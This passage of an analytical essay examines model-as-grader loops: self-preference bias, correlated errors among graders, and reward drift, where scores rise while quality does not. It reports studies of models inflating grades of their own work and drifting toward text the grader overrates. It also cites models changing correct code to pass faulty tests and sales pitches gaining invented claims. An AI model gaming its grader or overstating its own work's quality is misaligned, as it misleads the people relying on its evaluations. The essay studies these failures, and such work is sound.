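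Current models still show the effect. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. This is how the models treated their own answers:

| Model | Places higher than the other graders ranked it | Score compared with the other graders' (0 to 5 scale) | Share of rival answers ranked below its own |
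|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other graders did, by 1.22 places on average. They can't all have been right, because the last column averages 65%, and with fair graders it would average 50%, since each comparison has one winner and one loser. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so we don't yet know how far any one model was wrong.

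The bias appeared even though the authors' names were hidden, so hiding them does not fix it. Revealing the names reduced the bias slightly, by about 0.09 places. Removing the rubric made almost no difference.

In a loop with a pass threshold, scores matter more than ranks. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other graders did, enough to raise a 3.5 above a threshold of 4. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers near the top but gave them low scores, so it might send back drafts that other models would pass. These differences reflect each model's general strictness as well as any favouritism.

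A model can grade its own work favorably without anything like vanity. If it writes and grades by the same standards, it should find little to object to, just as an editor who likes short sentences will write them and also prefer them in other people's work. The model's grade is least informative when those standards are the problem.

Other studies find a weaker or less consistent effect. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. It took the rate at which each model chose its own answers and subtracted the rate at which it chose comparable answers by third parties. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against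 its own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after accounting for quality and excluding two graders that were poor at telling good work from bad. The size and even the direction of the effect seem to depend on the model and on how researchers decide that two texts are equally good.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) is the study closest to advertising copy. It reanalyses data that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. Five models each wrote descriptions of 109 products, and the same models then chose between those descriptions and human-written ones. A model was only 1.3 percentage points more likely to choose its own description than the general appeal of the text and the model's general habits would predict (95% interval −2.6 to 5.3). Żatuchin's company sells measurements of how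 AI systems describe brands, and he notes that the question bears on its business. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

Their shared taste was much stronger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose GPT-4's 36% of the time. A shop using one of these models as its grader could have switched to any of the others and still had a grader whose taste was very different from its customers'.

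### Errors that models from different companies share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of over 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no published link between them. A different brand name is therefore weak evidence that the underlying model is different.

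Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grading model passed wrong answers that matched its own mistakes, so it overrated models weaker than itself. It also underrated stronger models because it marked down correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

Newer models have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 correctly chose the better of two responses about 92% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean identical errors. Across the study's six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40).

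The correlation between these leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. A small model may therefore add more independent evidence than another leading one, but it also makes more mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%).

Using another model from the same company as the grader only partly solves the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested graders that never scored their own output. According to Żatuchin's review of the research, they still favoured text from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

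### What a panel of graders is worth

A panel averages out errors only to the extent that they differ. Suppose n graders score a headline, the errors in their scores have the same variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation r. The average has n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ² each, so:

```
variance of the panel's average error  = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n²

= σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

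variance with m independent graders    = σ² / m

the two are equal when               m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)
```

With a correlation of 0.5, 16 graders are equivalent to 16 / 8.5, or about 1.9, independent ones. As more graders are added, this number approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so even a thousand graders with a correlation of 0.5 would be equivalent to slightly less than two. GPT, Claude and Grok, whose correlation is 0.56, are together equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders.

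The formula concerns the random error in an average, and Hossain and colleagues caution that it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. The formula also leaves out any bias shared by every item. If every grader scores model-written copy half a point too high, the panel's average will be half a point too high no matter how many graders it has.

A second grader can still be useful. Suppose the shop releases a headline only if two graders pass it, and each wrongly passes 10% of the bad ones. Independent graders would both pass 1% of the bad headlines. If the two graders' errors on bad headlines instead have a correlation of 0.5, they would both pass 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%. The second grader then nearly halves the false passes, whereas a shop that assumed independence would expect a tenfold reduction.

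### Why agreement doesn't prove that a grade is right

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had answered the same question, and Kohli took the majority answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent graders.

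All nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. If the models had been equally accurate but independent, it would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel's majority vote was barely more accurate than its best member on this dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and less accurate on two others. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But a shop that wants to know how most people will read a headline would still get the wrong answer from a unanimous panel about one time in eleven.

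Repeating a grade with the same model adds even less. If a grader without the product page passes "Free Shipping on Every Bottle" 16 times in a row, the 16 grades provide about as much evidence as one, because their errors are almost perfectly correlated. They show that the grade is stable, which is useful when an item is near the threshold, but they don't show that shipping is free. *PReMISE* (2026), which audits rubrics for model graders, states that "agreement is not validity", because graders can agree on a flawed reading of the rubric.

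### When shared standards do no harm

A supporter of self-grading could reply that the writer and the grader are supposed to share standards, such as a 30-character limit on headlines. A shared standard is a problem only if it is wrong and nobody can tell. A grader that has to quote the product page can't easily approve the free-shipping headline, whatever its assumptions about online shops, and a program can check that the quotation appears on the page.

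Circular evaluation is less of a problem for length and most factual claims, which can be checked, as long as the loop actually makes the check. Pombal and colleagues had 12 models read texts and judge whether they met requirements that a program could verify, such as containing no commas. Eleven of the 12 were more likely to overlook a failure in their own text than in text by unrelated models, although the difference was statistically reliable for only two.

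The results were more striking for code, where the models read programs and judged whether they would pass a set of tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it wrongly passed its own failing programs at 20 times the rate it passed those of unrelated models. This is partly because a strong model's remaining bugs are hard to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups. Perhaps the model missed a bug when reading the code because of the same misunderstanding that caused it. Running the tests would have exposed all of these failures.

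Models can also misread a source in the same way. According to the bottle's page, drinks stay cold for 24 hours, and a model might accept that as support for "Ice-Cold Drinks for 24 Hours". Another model might agree, but a customer whose drink was cool but not icy would not. Tone can't be checked against a page, so a preference that the graders share but the customers don't could go unnoticed.

### Measuring what a different model adds

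Suppose a shop replaces its self-grading model with another company's model and false passes fall by half. The new model may have helped because its errors differ from the writer's, or simply because it is a better grader. To tell these apart, two models have to write headlines and both have to grade all of them. Here are some invented false-pass rates:

| | Model A grades | Model B grades |
|---|---|---|
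| Bad headlines by model A | 20% | 10% |
| Bad headlines by model B | 14% | 12% |

Moving A's headlines from grader A to grader B lowers the false-pass rate by 10 points, from 20% to 10%. But A also passes more of B's bad headlines than B does (14% versus 12%), so A is the weaker grader in general. The effect of grading one's own work is half the difference between the sum of the two self-graded rates and the sum of the other two: ((20 + 12) − (10 + 14)) / 2, or 4 points. The other 6 points come from B being the better or stricter grader.

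Before making this comparison, researchers should adjust the thresholds so that both graders reject the same share of good headlines. Otherwise a grader could look better just by rejecting more headlines. Both graders also need the same rubric and product page, and a fresh context. The editors who label the headlines shouldn't see any grades.

Detecting a 4-point effect reliably could take around 600 bad headlines from each model. If one headline in five is bad, editors would have to review about 3,000 per model, which is more than most shops could manage. A research group would be better suited to running this test, and it should spend its budget on more models before more headlines. For his own test, Żatuchin calculates that eight models with 200 trials per pairing would detect a 5-point preference 86% of the time. Five models with 1,000 trials per pairing would detect it 81% of the time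 and need about twice as many trials in total. Including at least two models from each company would show whether another model from the same company is different enough from the writer to be worth using as a grader.

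## Whether quality rises with the score over repeated rounds: reward drift

Suppose the bottle shop's loop runs for five rounds and the average score of its headlines rises from 3.1 to 4.3. The writer may have improved the headlines by removing false shipping claims and slang. The grader may have scored some versions too generously by chance, and the loop kept those. Or the rewrites may have drifted towards something the grader overrates, such as the word "premium", which doesn't help customers. All three can happen at once, and the average score alone isn't enough to tell which caused the rise.

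If scores rise because the headlines are improving, the shop has a reason to run more rounds. If they rise by luck, it has a reason to trust the final scores less. If they rise because the text is adapting to the grader, more rounds may make the headlines worse.

### How much of the rise is luck

Every score contains some error, so a loop that keeps the highest-scoring of several versions favours versions whose error raised their score, as well as good versions. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that an option chosen this way is worth less on average than its estimate, even if the estimates were unbiased before the choice. The paper is about business decisions, but the argument applies to any ranking by uncertain scores. In its example, quoted on the forum page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard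 deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85 because of random error alone.

Headlines do differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing among them is real. To find that part, assume that the score is quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve):

```
score = quality + error

q = variance of quality      e = variance of error      μ = average quality

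expected quality, given a score of s   = μ + [q / (q + e)] × (s − μ)

c = expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution

score gain from keeping the best of n  = c × √(q + e)
quality gain                           = [q / (q + e)] × c × √(q + e)

real share of the gain                 = q / (q + e)
```

The formula for expected quality also applies to the winner, because the loop chose it by score alone. With eight versions, c is about 1.42. If both variances are 1, the winner's score is about 2.0 above average but its quality is only about 1.0 above, so half the gain in score reflects higher quality.

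The share of the score gain that reflects real quality doesn't depend on the number of versions. Keeping the best of 32 instead of the best of 8 raises the quality gain from 1.0 to 1.5 and the score gain from 2.0 to 2.9, so the winner's score overstates its quality by more. A less reliable grader also widens this gap. If the variance of the grader's error is 3 instead of 1, the best of 8 gains 2.8 in score but only 0.7 in quality.

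Luck matters most when the versions are nearly the same. If a loop changes one word per round, quality varies little between versions, but the grader's error may vary as much as ever. Smith and Winkler likewise found that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, and this result still held after they corrected some of their simulated figures (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

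Their remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods, which here means pulling each score towards the average. If the headlines average 3 and one scores 5, the best guess at its quality is 4 when true quality and grading error have equal variances. A shop can roughly estimate how far to pull the scores by having the grader score the same headlines twice, independently. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.6, at most 60% of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality under these assumptions. The share could be much lower, because a grader that overrates headlines containing the word "premium" will do so both times.

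Averaging several gradings helps for the same reason and has the same limit. If all the error came from random variation between gradings, averaging five gradings of each patent draft, as Koike-Akino and colleagues did, would raise the real share from 50% to 83%.

In this model, keeping the highest-scoring version never lowers quality on average, though it may raise it very little. If readers like the later versions less than the earlier ones, luck alone does not explain it.

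### Which errors a loop can exploit

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes choosing among a fixed set of outputs from repeatedly revising them against an unchanged grader. Revision can produce text that would almost never have appeared in the first batch, including text that the grader scores very inaccurately. This can happen even if the writer has no information about the grader's errors. For example, if headlines with "premium" score higher and the loop keeps them, later rounds will contain more of them.

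Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a model judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had added the judge's preferred vocabulary to the prompt. The system's precision at identifying defects, which the explanations were supposed to reflect, did not change.

Some grading errors offer no such opportunity. As Wahi points out, a grader that scores everything too high by the same amount still ranks everything correctly, so choosing the highest score does no harm. But with a fixed pass threshold, the same error lets more bad items through. The patent study shows how different the two kinds of error can be, because Koike-Akino and colleagues compared the judge with an attorney on each criterion:

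| Criterion | Judge's average score minus the attorney's | Correlation with the attorney |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | +2.61 | 0.83 |
| Disclosure of the invention | +3.41 | 0.62 |
| Readiness to file | +1.57 | 0.21 |
| Strength of the claims | +0.06 | 0.10 |
| Resilience to a patent office's objections | +1.58 | 0.04 |

The judge scored the figures more than two points too high, but that would do little harm in a loop that only used the scores to rank drafts. Its scores for the strength of the claims were right on average but ranked the drafts poorly, perhaps partly because the drafts hardly differed on that criterion.

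### Five rounds on the same essay

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, July 2024) compared a loop's scores with human ratings round by round. The loop started from 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, was both writer and grader. The grader scored each essay from 1 to 10 overall and for grammar and punctuation, depth, details and style. It also gave written advice, which the writer used to revise the essay. The loop repeated this process five times.

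Pan and colleagues hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to rate the essays using the same rubric. Three people rated each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay, so no rater could reward an essay for having changed. A second copy of the model also scored each version without seeing the earlier ones. This offline grader gave no feedback, so it didn't influence the essays.

With GPT-3.5, the scores from the grader inside the loop started close to the human raters' scores, then rose and levelled off at a high level, while the human scores fell in the last round. The two agreed well only on grammar and punctuation, which kept improving by both measures. On the other criteria, the human scores stopped rising after one revision or fell in the last few rounds. This is roughly what one would expect if the grader recognises punctuation errors more reliably than shallow ideas.

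One of the essays that Pan and colleagues reproduce shows how the scores could rise. A student describes learning to lead a school choral speaking team and ends with a joke about reaching the top three. The grader gave the essay 7 for depth and suggested exploring how the experience had shaped the student's leadership style. GPT-3.5 added two sentences after the joke, beginning "This experience shaped my understanding of leadership", and the grader raised the depth score to 9. The new sentences mostly repeated the grader's advice, and they spoiled the ending. In the next round GPT-3.5 returned the same text, but the grader lowered the score for details from 9 to 7, so some of the movement in these scores was clearly noise.

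Pan and colleagues also varied how many previous rounds they showed the writer and the grader. When both got one round or both got three, there was a clear gap between the grader's scores and the human raters', and it was larger with three. When one got one round and the other got three, the gap was not statistically significant. This suggests that sharing the same history matters more than the amount of history, but each combination had only 23 essays, so I would not build a system around that distinction alone.

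The grader inside the loop may have inflated its scores because its context included its own advice and the writer's response to it. This fits the suspicion in *MaRGen* that a model raises its score because it expects a revision to be better. Pan and colleagues suggest instead that the writer and the grader exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. That seems less likely, because the offline grader was also GPT-3.5, and its scores stayed close to the human ones when it graded the essays without the earlier exchange.

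GPT-4 drifted less. It still overrated the intermediate versions, but the human scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling.

### Ten rounds of translation

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran loops of up to ten rounds with six models. They measured self-bias, the average difference between a model's score for its own output and the output's true quality. Their loop kept a rewrite only if the model itself scored it higher than the previous version.

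GPT-4 and Gemini scored their own translations into English from four languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, as improving, but an automatic comparison with reference translations did not confirm this. A graduate student also scored a sample of the Yoruba translations from before and after the ten rounds and found no measurable improvement. Compared with the student's scores, GPT-4 overrated its work by 8.1 points on a 25-point scale before the ten rounds and by 14.6 points after them, while Gemini's overrating grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points. Only one person scored the sample, but the result agrees with the automatic comparison.

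GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. Its first draft described four rats without diabetes that had developed it. Over two rewrites, GPT-4 changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then to "he elaborated", but didn't correct the errors about the rats and the diabetes. The score it gave its own translation rose from −11 to −10 and then to 0, which means a perfect translation. The human scores for the same three versions were −11, −12 and −11.

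Rewriting did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic measure. On the keyword task from Self-Refine, the share of GPT-3.5's texts with all the keywords also rose, from around 2% to 20% by the fifth round, before levelling off. The model's own estimate of its coverage rose much faster.

Some of the growth in self-bias must be luck, because the loop kept a version only when its score went up. This effect can be strong even without rewriting. In another test by Xu and colleagues, three open models each wrote up to 32 translations of a sentence and picked the one they scored highest. LLaMA 2 overrated its chosen translation by 8.8 points with one candidate and by 20.9 with 32. A growing gap between score and quality therefore doesn't prove that the text has adapted to the grader.

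Translation quality rose over the rounds when Xu and colleagues replaced the model's feedback with that of a program that could see the reference translation. The program gave the model only the location, type and severity of each error. Within two rewrites, GPT-4 corrected "rats" to "four-month-old mice". It was evidently able to fix the sentence, but its own grading had given it no reason to.

### When the score is right and something else gets worse

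A loop can also improve the quality it measures while worsening one it doesn't. In *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Alexander Pan and three colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite tweets to increase engagement. Toxicity rose along with engagement, as judged by simulated readers, according to the summary of that work in the essay study by Pan and colleagues. The engagement score may have been accurate. A better one would not have solved the problem, but a separate limit on toxicity might have.

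Optimising for sales appeal carries the same risk. El and Zou trained models on the sales pitches that simulated shoppers preferred. One product was a case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model's pitch didn't mention the material. After training on winning pitches, the model's pitch mentioned "high-quality materials". A model also trained to predict the shoppers' comments described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which the product description never mentioned. Nobody had rewarded false claims, but naming a specific material presumably makes a pitch more appealing.

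The percentages in this study can make the effect on sales pitches look larger than it was. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 products, so Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation means roughly 27 misleading pitches instead of 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their results for social media posts are stronger but inconsistent. After the same kind of training, the number of Qwen's posts with false information rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024, while Llama's fell from about 80 to 57. Training for appeal can make a model less truthful, but it doesn't always do so.

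El and Zou changed the models' weights in a single round of training, so their results don't show whether false claims accumulate when a loop rewrites the same pitch several times.

### What newer models do

The essay and translation experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024, and the GPT-4 results suggested that stronger models might drift less. Koike-Akino and colleagues come close to repeating the essay experiment with a 2026 model. Their judge's scores for patent drafts rose over four rounds of guided revision, but they used the attorney's scores only to measure agreement with the judge across drafts, not to track quality from round to round. We therefore don't know whether the attorney would have seen the same improvement, a smaller one or none.

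*HLER* (2026), a system in which agents write economics papers, has a similar limitation because the same reviewer gave the advice and the scores. Over 12 runs, the reviewer's average score rose from 4.8 to 5.9 after one revision and reached 6.3 in the final drafts. Clarity gained 2.1 points and novelty only 0.3, a plausible pattern that resembles the essays, where grammar improved more than ideas did.

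In programming, *COBALT* (2026) tested whether models would keep a correct program when some of the tests were wrong. Even the latest models often changed their code to pass the faulty tests. In the bottle shop example, the writer would be changing a correct headline because the grader wrongly gave the bottle's capacity as 500 ml.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides the clearest recent measurements, although Zhou trained small open models instead of having them rewrite text. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and learned from the ones it accepted. Zhou stopped it from reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones,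 accuracy rose by about three points and the acceptance rate did not inflate.

The new wrong answers were also more convincing to other models. A Llama model accepted 48% of the wrong answers before training and 57% after, and a Gemma model's acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%. Zhou also tried a panel of models from three families that accepted an answer only if all of them agreed, but it still passed 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44%. The text adapted to a weakness that the graders share. This is much harder to explain as luck, because the other models had no part in choosing the answers.

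How far a pass rate can exceed the true success rate depends on how many items are bad:

```
pass rate − share good = (share bad × false-pass rate) − (share good × false-rejection rate)
```

The pass rate can't exceed 100%, so it can overstate quality by at most 20 points if 80% of the shop's headlines are good, but by up to 80 points if only 20% are. Zhou's results fit this limit: when the models could reason normally and got 76% to 88% of the answers right, the gap was only 9 to 13 points. A strong writer therefore limits how far the score can drift from quality, but the gap could still be large for a difficult criterion, such as whether a headline will attract clicks.

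### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

Four simple changes to a loop might limit reward drift, and they address different parts of the problem:

| Countermeasure | What it can prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the number of rounds | Damage from late rewrites | Errors in the early rounds |
| Keep the best-scoring version | Replacing a version with one the grader likes less | Lucky scores and text the grader overrates |
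| Grade in a fresh context | Generosity caused by seeing earlier rounds | The grader's other errors |
| Add a grader that gives no feedback and chooses nothing | Mistaking a rise in the first grader's score for proof of improvement | Errors that both graders share |

Several studies support a low cap on revision rounds. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026), which generates surveys of scientific literature, scored best on citations, structure and content at the third revision, so its developers stop there. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, up to five passes of self-revision gained little after the first. Starting from another model's answer sometimes produced a larger first step but no lasting gains. The human raters in the essay study saw little improvement after one revision except in grammar. The best cap depends on the task, since GPT-3.5 was still adding keywords in the fifth round. A content team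 could reasonably start with two or three rounds, but none of these results come from advertising copy.

Keeping the best version has a more mixed record. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) compared a loop that always accepted the latest rewrite with one where a judge decided whether to accept it. Without the judge, the answers became wordier, and the ninth rewrite beat the sixth only 40% of the time. With the judge, the fourth rewrite beat the original every time, but that result is nearly guaranteed if the same judge also made these comparisons. Xu and colleagues' loop also kept only the rewrites that scored higher, and its translations did not improve. Keeping the best version helps only to the extent that the grader can tell which version is better, which may be why the Anthropic engineer sometimes preferred a middle version despite its lower score.

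The best evidence for a fresh context is the offline grader in the essay study. But a fresh context wasn't enough in the translation study, where the model was given only the latest version or feedback and still overrated its work more and more. The two results are compatible because the offline grader's scores had no effect on the essays, so the loop could not select for its mistakes. In the translation study, the grader's score decided which version to keep, so an overrated version was more likely to be kept. Pan and colleagues did not test a fresh grader that also gave feedback, so their results don't separate the benefit of the missing history from the benefit of keeping the grader out of the loop.

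A second grader that isn't used to choose versions can show how much of the measured gain is luck. In the example with eight versions, a second grader with independent errors would show a gain of about 1.0 instead of 2.0. If the two graders' errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would show about 1.5, which is still too high but would reveal that something was wrong. Once the shop also uses the second grader to choose versions, this advantage starts to disappear, because the shop becomes more likely to keep versions that the second grader overrates by chance.

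Zhou's panel shows how much a second grader can miss, but Zhou also found a change that worked far better. The Qwen grader still passed 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute each one. It passed only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading, even though that one was still in view. Using this grader as the training reward prevented the drift altogether.

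Zhou tested this on problems with a single correct answer. A headline has no single correct answer, but its factual claims can be checked against the product page. The shop could have the grader write down the bottle's capacity, cooling time and delivery terms from that page before comparing them with the headline. There is no correct tone for the grader to write down first, so the shop would still need its editors to compare early and late versions without knowing which is which.

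## Whether a grader that reads only the text can predict how an audience responds

A grader that scores headlines for likely clicks is making a forecast. A/B tests can be used to check such forecasts because they record which of two versions did better with real people.

### Why most tested changes don't win

In an A/B test, chance determines whether each visitor sees the existing version (the control, or A) or the changed one (the variant, or B). This makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. By convention, a result is statistically significant if two equally good versions would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time.

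Only 10% to 20% of the experiments that experts design at Google and Bing improve the main measure, according to figures from Ron Kohavi, a specialist in online experiments, cited in *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026). That is well below the one in three implied by the reports that Park and Choi cite. One likely reason is that a mature site has few obvious faults left to fix, as was true of Park and Choi's simulated page after their agent had made three changes. Many of the remaining ideas probably have effects too small to detect.

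This makes a forecast hard to use as a pass decision. Suppose 15 of 100 new headlines would beat the bottle shop's current one, and a grader passes 70% of those 15 and 30% of the other 85. It passes about 36 headlines, of which 10 or 11 are winners. The share of winners nearly doubles, from 15% to 29%, which would help the shop choose what to test, but about seven in ten of the passing headlines still wouldn't beat the current one.

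### Picking winners from screenshots

Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells an AI grader for web pages. He and his colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, screenshots of both versions from 330 A/B tests on commercial sites and asked which version had won. They ran the model 16 to 20 times on each test, balancing the order of the images across runs, and took the majority answer.

The model's choices matched the real winners with a kappa of 0.141 (95% interval 0.034 to 0.248), slightly better than chance. The tests came from the case library of an agency that improves websites, and 44% of the recorded winners had won by statistically insignificant margins. On the 150 significant tests, kappa was 0.108 with an interval from −0.049 to 0.264, which is compatible with no skill.

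Dooskin interprets the lower figure as a sign that the model and the agency share expectations about what will win. On a close test, the agency's label may partly reflect what its staff expected to win, and the model learned similar expectations from its training data. That is plausible, but the two intervals overlap almost completely, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

Comparing graders with each other gives better evidence. Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with a kappa of 0.74, and Flash agreed with itself at 0.88 across two different prompts. None of these graders agreed with the real outcomes much above 0.2. Sixteen votes were equivalent to about two independent ones, by the effective-panel calculation from the section on circular evaluation.

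The larger model was no better at picking winners. On the 159 tests that both models judged, Pro's kappa was 0.178 and Flash's was 0.214, and Pro cost about 2.8 times as much. Dooskin calls the two models equivalent, but he had counted any difference under 0.20 in either direction as equivalence, and that margin is about as large as the kappas themselves. Still, the interval for the difference makes it unlikely that Pro was better by more than about 0.08. A rule based only on which type of change usually wins was almost no help, with a kappa of 0.015, so a rubric of "best practices" may have little to do with what wins.

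### How experts did on the same kind of test

If experts could pick winners from screenshots, the model's poor results would suggest a weakness in the model. Dooskin recruited 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B testing and gave each 50 significant tests from the library, half won by the original and half by the variant. Dooskin excluded people who had studied the library and left any test that a participant recognised out of the scoring.

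The experts were right 48.5% of the time, with a kappa of −0.03. Their majority vote got 24 of the 50 right. They were no more accurate when they felt confident (49.3%). But they agreed with each other quite strongly, at 0.53, so the 15 of them were equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts.

Dooskin reports a similar outcome for Kohavi's own quiz. More than 200 practitioners predicted the results of eight real tests, with a prize for getting six right. Nobody won, and the average was 2.3 correct. That is close to what guessing would produce if each question had three possible answers, such as better, worse and no difference.

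These results don't show that the model beats the experts, because the experts' interval of −0.24 to 0.17 includes the model's overall kappa of 0.141, and the model's figure comes from a different mix of tests. But they do suggest that much of what decides a test isn't visible in the text. An editor who approves the bottle headlines can tell whether they sound like the shop, but may be no better than the model at predicting which will attract clicks.

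### Answering only when confident

A grader can abstain when its votes are split. Dooskin let the model name a winner only if at least four-fifths of its votes agreed. The model then answered on 49% of the tests, and its kappa on the significant ones rose from 0.108 to 0.311 (interval 0.025 to 0.555).

This is promising, since a shop could act on the confident half and test the rest. But Dooskin looked at four settings of this rule after seeing the data, and the one above gave the best result on the significant tests. Kappa fell to 0.267 when nine-tenths of the votes had to agree and to 0.165 when all of them did, although it should rise with stricter settings if agreement among votes tracks skill. The intervals are too wide to support a firm conclusion about the decline.

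Dooskin then tried the unanimous rule on 109 tests that he had kept out of the calibration runs, though an earlier run under different settings had scored most of them. The model answered on 33:

| | Variant won | Original won | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chose the variant | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| Model chose the original | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 31 | 2 | 33 |

It was right on 25 of the 33, or 75.8%, which sounds respectable. But the agency's library consists mostly of successes, and the variant had won 31 of these tests. A program that always chose the variant, without looking at either page, would have been right 93.9% of the time. Kappa takes this into account:

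```
observed agreement = 25/33                               = 0.758
chance agreement   = (27/33 × 31/33) + (6/33 × 2/33)     = 0.780
kappa              = (0.758 − 0.780) / (1 − 0.780)       = −0.10
```

A negative kappa means the model did slightly worse than random guessing that chose the variant just as often. It went against the variant six times and was wrong each time, and it also missed both tests that the original won.

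The result also depends heavily on those two tests. If the model had got them right and nothing else had changed, kappa would have been about 0.34. Dooskin therefore treats the trial as inconclusive and estimates that a proper one needs 140 to 180 unanimous answers. He has registered a further trial on about 300 tests from a partner company, but if the model is unanimous as often as before, that trial would yield only about 90 unanimous answers.

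The model was very consistent even where it was wrong. An earlier run had reached unanimous verdicts on 31 of the same tests, and the later run reached the same verdict on all 31. In one test, all 36 votes across the two runs went to an interactive sign-up process that introduced visitors to the product gradually, but the plain sign-up page won by a significant margin.

Squoosh has an obvious interest in these results, but it published many that count against its product, and it fixed its main hypotheses and decision rules before collecting predictions. This makes the negative findings fairly easy to believe. The confident-answer result deserves more caution because it is the one that would help the company commercially.

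### The right direction but too small an effect

A grader might predict a broad pattern in what readers like even if it can't pick the winner of a particular test. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Spotify researchers Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) checked this using headline tests run from 2013 to 2015 by Upworthy, a site known for its viral stories. In 417 of these tests, one headline was a question and the other wasn't. The researchers had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, predict each headline's click-through rate ten times and averaged the predictions.

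They also tried to correct the predictions with real data, a step they call calibration:

```
calibrated rate  = average real click-through rate of headlines with
                   the same predicted rate and the same known features

estimated effect = average calibrated rate of the questions
                   − average calibrated rate of the other headlines
```

The known features were the headline's length, the week of the test and the number of headlines in that test. Few headlines match exactly on these features, so a statistical model has to estimate the averages. Persson and colleagues tried a linear model and two flexible methods, always learning the correction from tests other than the one they applied it to.

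| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question on the click-through rate, in percentage points | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| Model, uncorrected | −0.045 | 39% |
| Model, straight-line correction | −0.056 | 48% |
| Model, gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Model, random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The model correctly predicted that questions would attract fewer clicks, but it recovered less than half of the effect, both before calibration and after straight-line calibration. With the flexible methods, the estimates were still about a third too small, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. Persson and colleagues describe the gap as closed, which goes a little too far because the data can't show whether the remaining shortfall is real.

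The model is unlikely to have relied on memorised results. When given the first four words of 300 of the headlines, it could not complete them. It may still have read articles about which Upworthy headlines worked.

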